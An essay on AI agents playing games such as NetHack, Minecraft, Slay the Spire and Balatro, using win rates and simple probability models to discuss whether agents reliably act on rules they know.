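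Kenny wrote none of the harness and did not read its code. Astra's program connected to the game through a terminal and added some structure to what the terminal displayed. It could send several commands at once without blindly repeating a key, and small helper programs did the tedious work. Astra kept its memory in files instead of one long conversation.

Astra could also consult NetHack's source code, which contains exact rules that the screen never shows, such as the formula for when a corpse becomes dangerous. *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) describes reading the source as practically a rite of passage for the game's enthusiasts. Like the wiki, though, the source doesn't show what lies behind a door in the current game.

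The win also tested how Astra handled the staircase that ended so many of BALROG's games. The only way to win is to climb it with the Amulet of Yendor, which leads to the five final levels. Astra therefore had to avoid the staircase for almost the entire game and then take it. An agent that always refused to take it would have survived longer than BALROG's agents but could never have won.

A hero can also lose on the last move by offering the Amulet at the wrong altar. The final level has three high altars, one for each alignment in the game. Astra had to choose the right one on its first try, more than 37,000 turns after the start.

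It is much harder to say why Astra succeeded where earlier agents failed. Kenny tested GPT-5.2 in January with a hand-built harness, and by September the model, harness, memory and reference material had all changed. The source code could have corrected bad predictions, the files could have kept track of the situation, and the helper programs could have applied a rule on every turn. A stronger model could also have done all of this better without help. Running both models in both harnesses would at least separate the effect of the model from that of the software.

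### How much one win in three attempts can show

Suppose again that fatal mistakes are independent and equally likely on every turn. If an agent has a chance $S$ of getting through a game as long as Astra's, its chance of winning at least one of three such games is

$$1-(1-S)^3$$

With one fatal mistake per 9,100 turns, that chance would be 5%, so Astra's actual rate was probably lower. For comparison, GPT-4 Turbo survived an average of 2,627 turns in NetPlay when it had a written guide. At that rate of fatal mistakes, an agent would complete a 37,140-turn game about once in 1.4 million attempts.

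The comparison is rough because the danger in NetHack varies. A new hero can die from a few bad hits, while an experienced one has armour, magical protections and much more health. The calculation also counts only the mistakes that killed the hero. Astra could have made hundreds of other mistakes by ignoring rules it knew, and survived them because its hero was strong enough.

Three games are even weaker evidence of how often Astra would win. An agent that wins 1% of its games has a 3% chance of winning within three attempts, and one that wins 80% of its games has a 4% chance of losing the first two. Astra's win rate could plausibly be almost anywhere between 1% and 80%. If Astra improved its harness or notes between attempts, the three games don't measure a single win rate. Astra came close to winning on its first attempt, which makes it less likely that the third game was a lucky win by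 an agent that normally dies early.

Kenny has published all three runs, and the two losses are probably better evidence about the knowing-doing gap than the win. A researcher could find the decisions that led to each death and check whether Astra's notes already contained a rule against them. The winning run would also be useful, because it must contain many times when a known rule applied. Counting how often Astra followed the rule would give a lapse rate that doesn't depend on whether the hero happened to survive.

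### Beginner-friendly heroes, lucky dungeons and search

Ryan and his co-authors work at Antithesis, a software-testing company whose founders set out to build a program that could beat NetHack. They describe the wins by conventional bots and AI agents, including Astra's, as narrow and dependent on "lucky seeds" and "beginner-friendly" roles. A seed is the number from which the game generates its dungeon and random events. They add that no such system could win reliably and quickly with any kind of hero.

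The objection about roles is fair. A Valkyrie starts with good weapons, plenty of health and resistance to cold. A dwarven Valkyrie can also see warm creatures in the dark, and most inhabitants of the Gnomish Mines, an early branch of the dungeon, leave her alone. These advantages let her survive mistakes that would kill a Tourist, who starts with far weaker fighting skills. Winning as often with a Tourist would be much stronger evidence that Astra reliably acts on what it knows.

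The role of luck is harder to judge. Astra nearly won on its first attempt, which is some evidence that it didn't need an exceptionally lucky dungeon. But a lucky dungeon can supply strong armour early, and no one can tell from a single win how much such finds mattered.

Conventional programs had also beaten NetHack before any language model did. When Antithesis began working on the game in 2020, they had won twice, both times on an older version. One win was by SWAGGINZZZ, a bot that won very quickly as a Tourist in 2019 by predicting the game's random numbers. The developers soon closed the loophole it used. Because SWAGGINZZZ could work out in advance which risks would succeed, it had little need for ordinary caution, so its win doesn't show whether a player with normal information can follow safety rules.

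Antithesis's own results look far better than Astra's. Ryan and colleagues report that their system finds a winning path within five minutes on nearly 80% of seeds, with a median time on those seeds of under two minutes. AI agents can direct the system by describing part of a strategy and leaving the rest to the search.

The system explores many possible continuations of the same game, which is a different task from playing a game. If the hero eats a corpse and dies, the search can go back to just before that and try something else. An ordinary player has to decide whether to eat without seeing the result first.

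A small calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a game has $m$ stages, and a player has a chance $q$ of surviving each one. A player with one life wins with probability

$$P_{one} = q^m$$

while a search that can try each stage up to $k$ times wins with probability

$$P_{search} = \left[1-(1-q)^k\right]^m$$

A player with one life and a 50% chance of surviving each of 20 stages wins about once in a million games. A search that allows 20 tries per stage almost always wins, using about 40 tries in total, even though its individual decisions are no better than the player's. We therefore can't infer from the success rate of Antithesis's system how often an agent would follow a rule on the first try.

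Researchers could still measure the knowing-doing gap by rewinding a game. They could return an agent 100 times to the moment before it decides whether to eat questionable food, with the same log and inventory, and count how often it eats. That would give a rate for one decision, which neither Astra's win nor BALROG's pass-or-fail grades provide.

### Minecraft, where dead players return

Minecraft players can retry dangerous stages without rewinding the game. A player who dies normally drops their belongings and comes back to life elsewhere in the same world, where everything they built is still there.

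In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) put four agents running on Google's model into a newly generated world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy. The agents chose their own roles and wrote their own programs with Mineflayer, an open-source library for controlling Minecraft characters. They coordinated through the game's chat and a shared memory. The researchers could stop the run but had no reason to intervene.

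The agents killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes. To reach it, they first had to collect materials in the Nether, a separate and dangerous dimension. They then had to use these materials to find an underground stronghold and go through its portal to the End, the dragon's dimension. They also had to destroy the ten crystals that heal the dragon. Each stage below runs from when the first agent reached one milestone to when the first agent reached the next.

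| Stage | Time taken | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| From bare hands to a portal to the Nether | 1 h 42 min | 6% |
| To the first blaze rods, a material from the Nether | 2 h 35 min | 9% |
| To the Eyes of Ender, which lead to the stronghold | 6 h 26 min | 24% |
| Into the stronghold and on to the End | 2 h 50 min | 10% |
| Destroying the ten crystals | 13 h 1 min | 48% |
| Killing the dragon | 40 min | 2% |

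The agents died 605 times, or about 151 deaths each, one roughly every 11 minutes. If death had been permanent, as in NetHack, four deaths would have ended the attempt, but here the team could keep going. The team spent nearly half of the run on the crystals. A crystal stays destroyed when the player who broke it dies, so even an attack that killed an agent could bring the team closer to winning.

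Not all of these deaths were lapses. An agent that knows it will come back may reasonably take a risk that would be foolish in NetHack, especially if teammates can recover its belongings, as they did here. Faulty programs must also have caused some deaths, since the agents wrote and debugged 2,783 programs, or 4.6 for every death. To find a knowing-doing gap, a researcher would have to look for deaths that an agent had good reason to avoid and had already described how to prevent.

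The run took place on Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage and hunger can't kill. An agent that knows it should eat but forgets will lose some health but won't starve to death. Minecraft's hardcore mode would be a closer comparison with NetHack, since a dead player can't return and the difficulty is always Hard.

Faldor and colleagues give a stronger demonstration of another ability, keeping a plan going for more than a day. The team of agents had to remember its goal through hundreds of setbacks and thousands of dependent steps. The chat and shared memory probably helped, because an agent that lost track of the plan could get it back from the others. A run with one agent would show how much of the persistence came from working as a team.

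GPT-6 Astra did less well in a Minecraft test. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* reports that Astra farmed potatoes for hours after a monster called a creeper blew up its character. Astra still got further than any other AI system in the 141-hour test.

Astra may have lost track of its goal, which would be a failure of execution control. It may also have been rebuilding its food supply after losing its belongings, which would be sensible for a while but hardly for several hours. Either way, the potato episode is an example of a failure that survival statistics miss, because a player can follow every safety rule and still make no progress. A NetHack agent that played this way would seem very reliable until it ran out of food.

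Runs like this are cheap enough to repeat. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* reports an estimated token cost of $520 for the Gemini team. Twenty such runs would cost about $10,400, less than the $19,000 to $26,000 for each evaluation of Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar environments.

### Repeated runs of card games

Slay the Spire gives a better idea of how reliable agents are, because its runs are much shorter than NetHack's and researchers can repeat them. The player climbs a tower and fights monsters with a deck of cards that grows along the way. As in NetHack, death ends the run, and the next run is different. Epoch AI reports that language models win more than 90% of runs at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest.

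Suppose one model won 90% of easy runs and 20% of hard ones. If all its losses came from independent fatal mistakes, we could estimate the average number of such mistakes per run as

$$\lambda = -\ln S$$

where $S$ is now the share of runs it wins. This gives 0.11 at the easy setting and 1.61 at the hard one, about 15 times as many. The model has the same general knowledge of strategy in both cases. What changes is how much the game punishes a bad decision, and also how good a decision has to be. A careless choice that costs a little health on an easy run can be fatal on a hard one.

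A player can therefore lapse often and still win most of its games at an easy setting. The same applies to Astra's Valkyrie, which also had a comfortable margin for error. But not every loss at the hardest setting comes from a lapse, because winning there takes more foresight about which cards will work together many fights later. A player could follow every rule it knows and still lose because it predicted badly.

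The results also show that a single win can easily mislead. An agent that wins only 20% of its runs has a 49% chance of winning at least one of three. If someone stopped after the first win and published it, the report would be accurate, but readers wouldn't learn that the agent loses 80% of its runs. The same could be true of Astra in NetHack.

Repeated wins at a high difficulty are more convincing. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI enthusiast builds GPT-6 Astra-powered bot to take on Balatro's Gold Stake*, a bot running on Astra repeatedly beat Balatro on its hardest difficulty. In Balatro, the player makes poker hands and collects cards that multiply their value, so a good decision often depends on a long calculation. The bot used Python for its numerical tools, so the model didn't have to do the kind of step-by-step arithmetic that caused so many errors in the adding task of Sinha and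 colleagues. The wins are evidence that Astra can choose well when it is given the numbers, but we would need the number of losses to calculate a win rate.

### Familiar and unfamiliar games

NetHack, Minecraft and Slay the Spire all have large wikis, and a model has probably read much of them in training. Portal, a puzzle game from 2007, has walkthroughs for every test chamber. The technology site tbreak reports that Astra completed Portal using screenshots, the character's coordinates and a system for retaining information over a long session. The experiment lasted almost 24 hours but included only about two hours of active play, because the game paused while Astra was thinking. Without these pauses, Astra might have failed because it reacted too slowly.

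Well-documented games are useful for studying the knowing-doing gap. When an agent loses a game it has read a great deal about, ignorance is less likely to explain the loss than in an unfamiliar game, where the agent may never have discovered the rule. Critics can reasonably say, however, that finishing a well-documented game doesn't show that a model could have worked out the solutions for itself.

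Wins in unfamiliar games also show that an agent can learn how a game works and then act on what it has learned. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize observed that Astra turned each new environment into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track it. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. An agent that learned the rules but failed to act on them would have wasted many more moves. Memory still mattered a great deal, since Astra scored far lower when the software kept only its notes.

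Claude Opus 5's success in a small custom-made text adventure is similar evidence, because such a game offers far less opportunity to recall a published solution than *Zork* does. But one solved adventure, like one NetHack win, doesn't measure reliability. Epoch AI's repeated tests on Earthborne Rangers, another obscure game, are a better guide.

All of these unfamiliar games are much shorter or more forgiving than NetHack. A harder test would change some of NetHack's rules, as *Mars* did with Crafter's, and withhold the source code. For example, old meat might be safe and fresh meat poisonous. An agent would have to notice the change, remember it, and follow the new rule whenever its hero was hungry, despite having read the opposite about NetHack.
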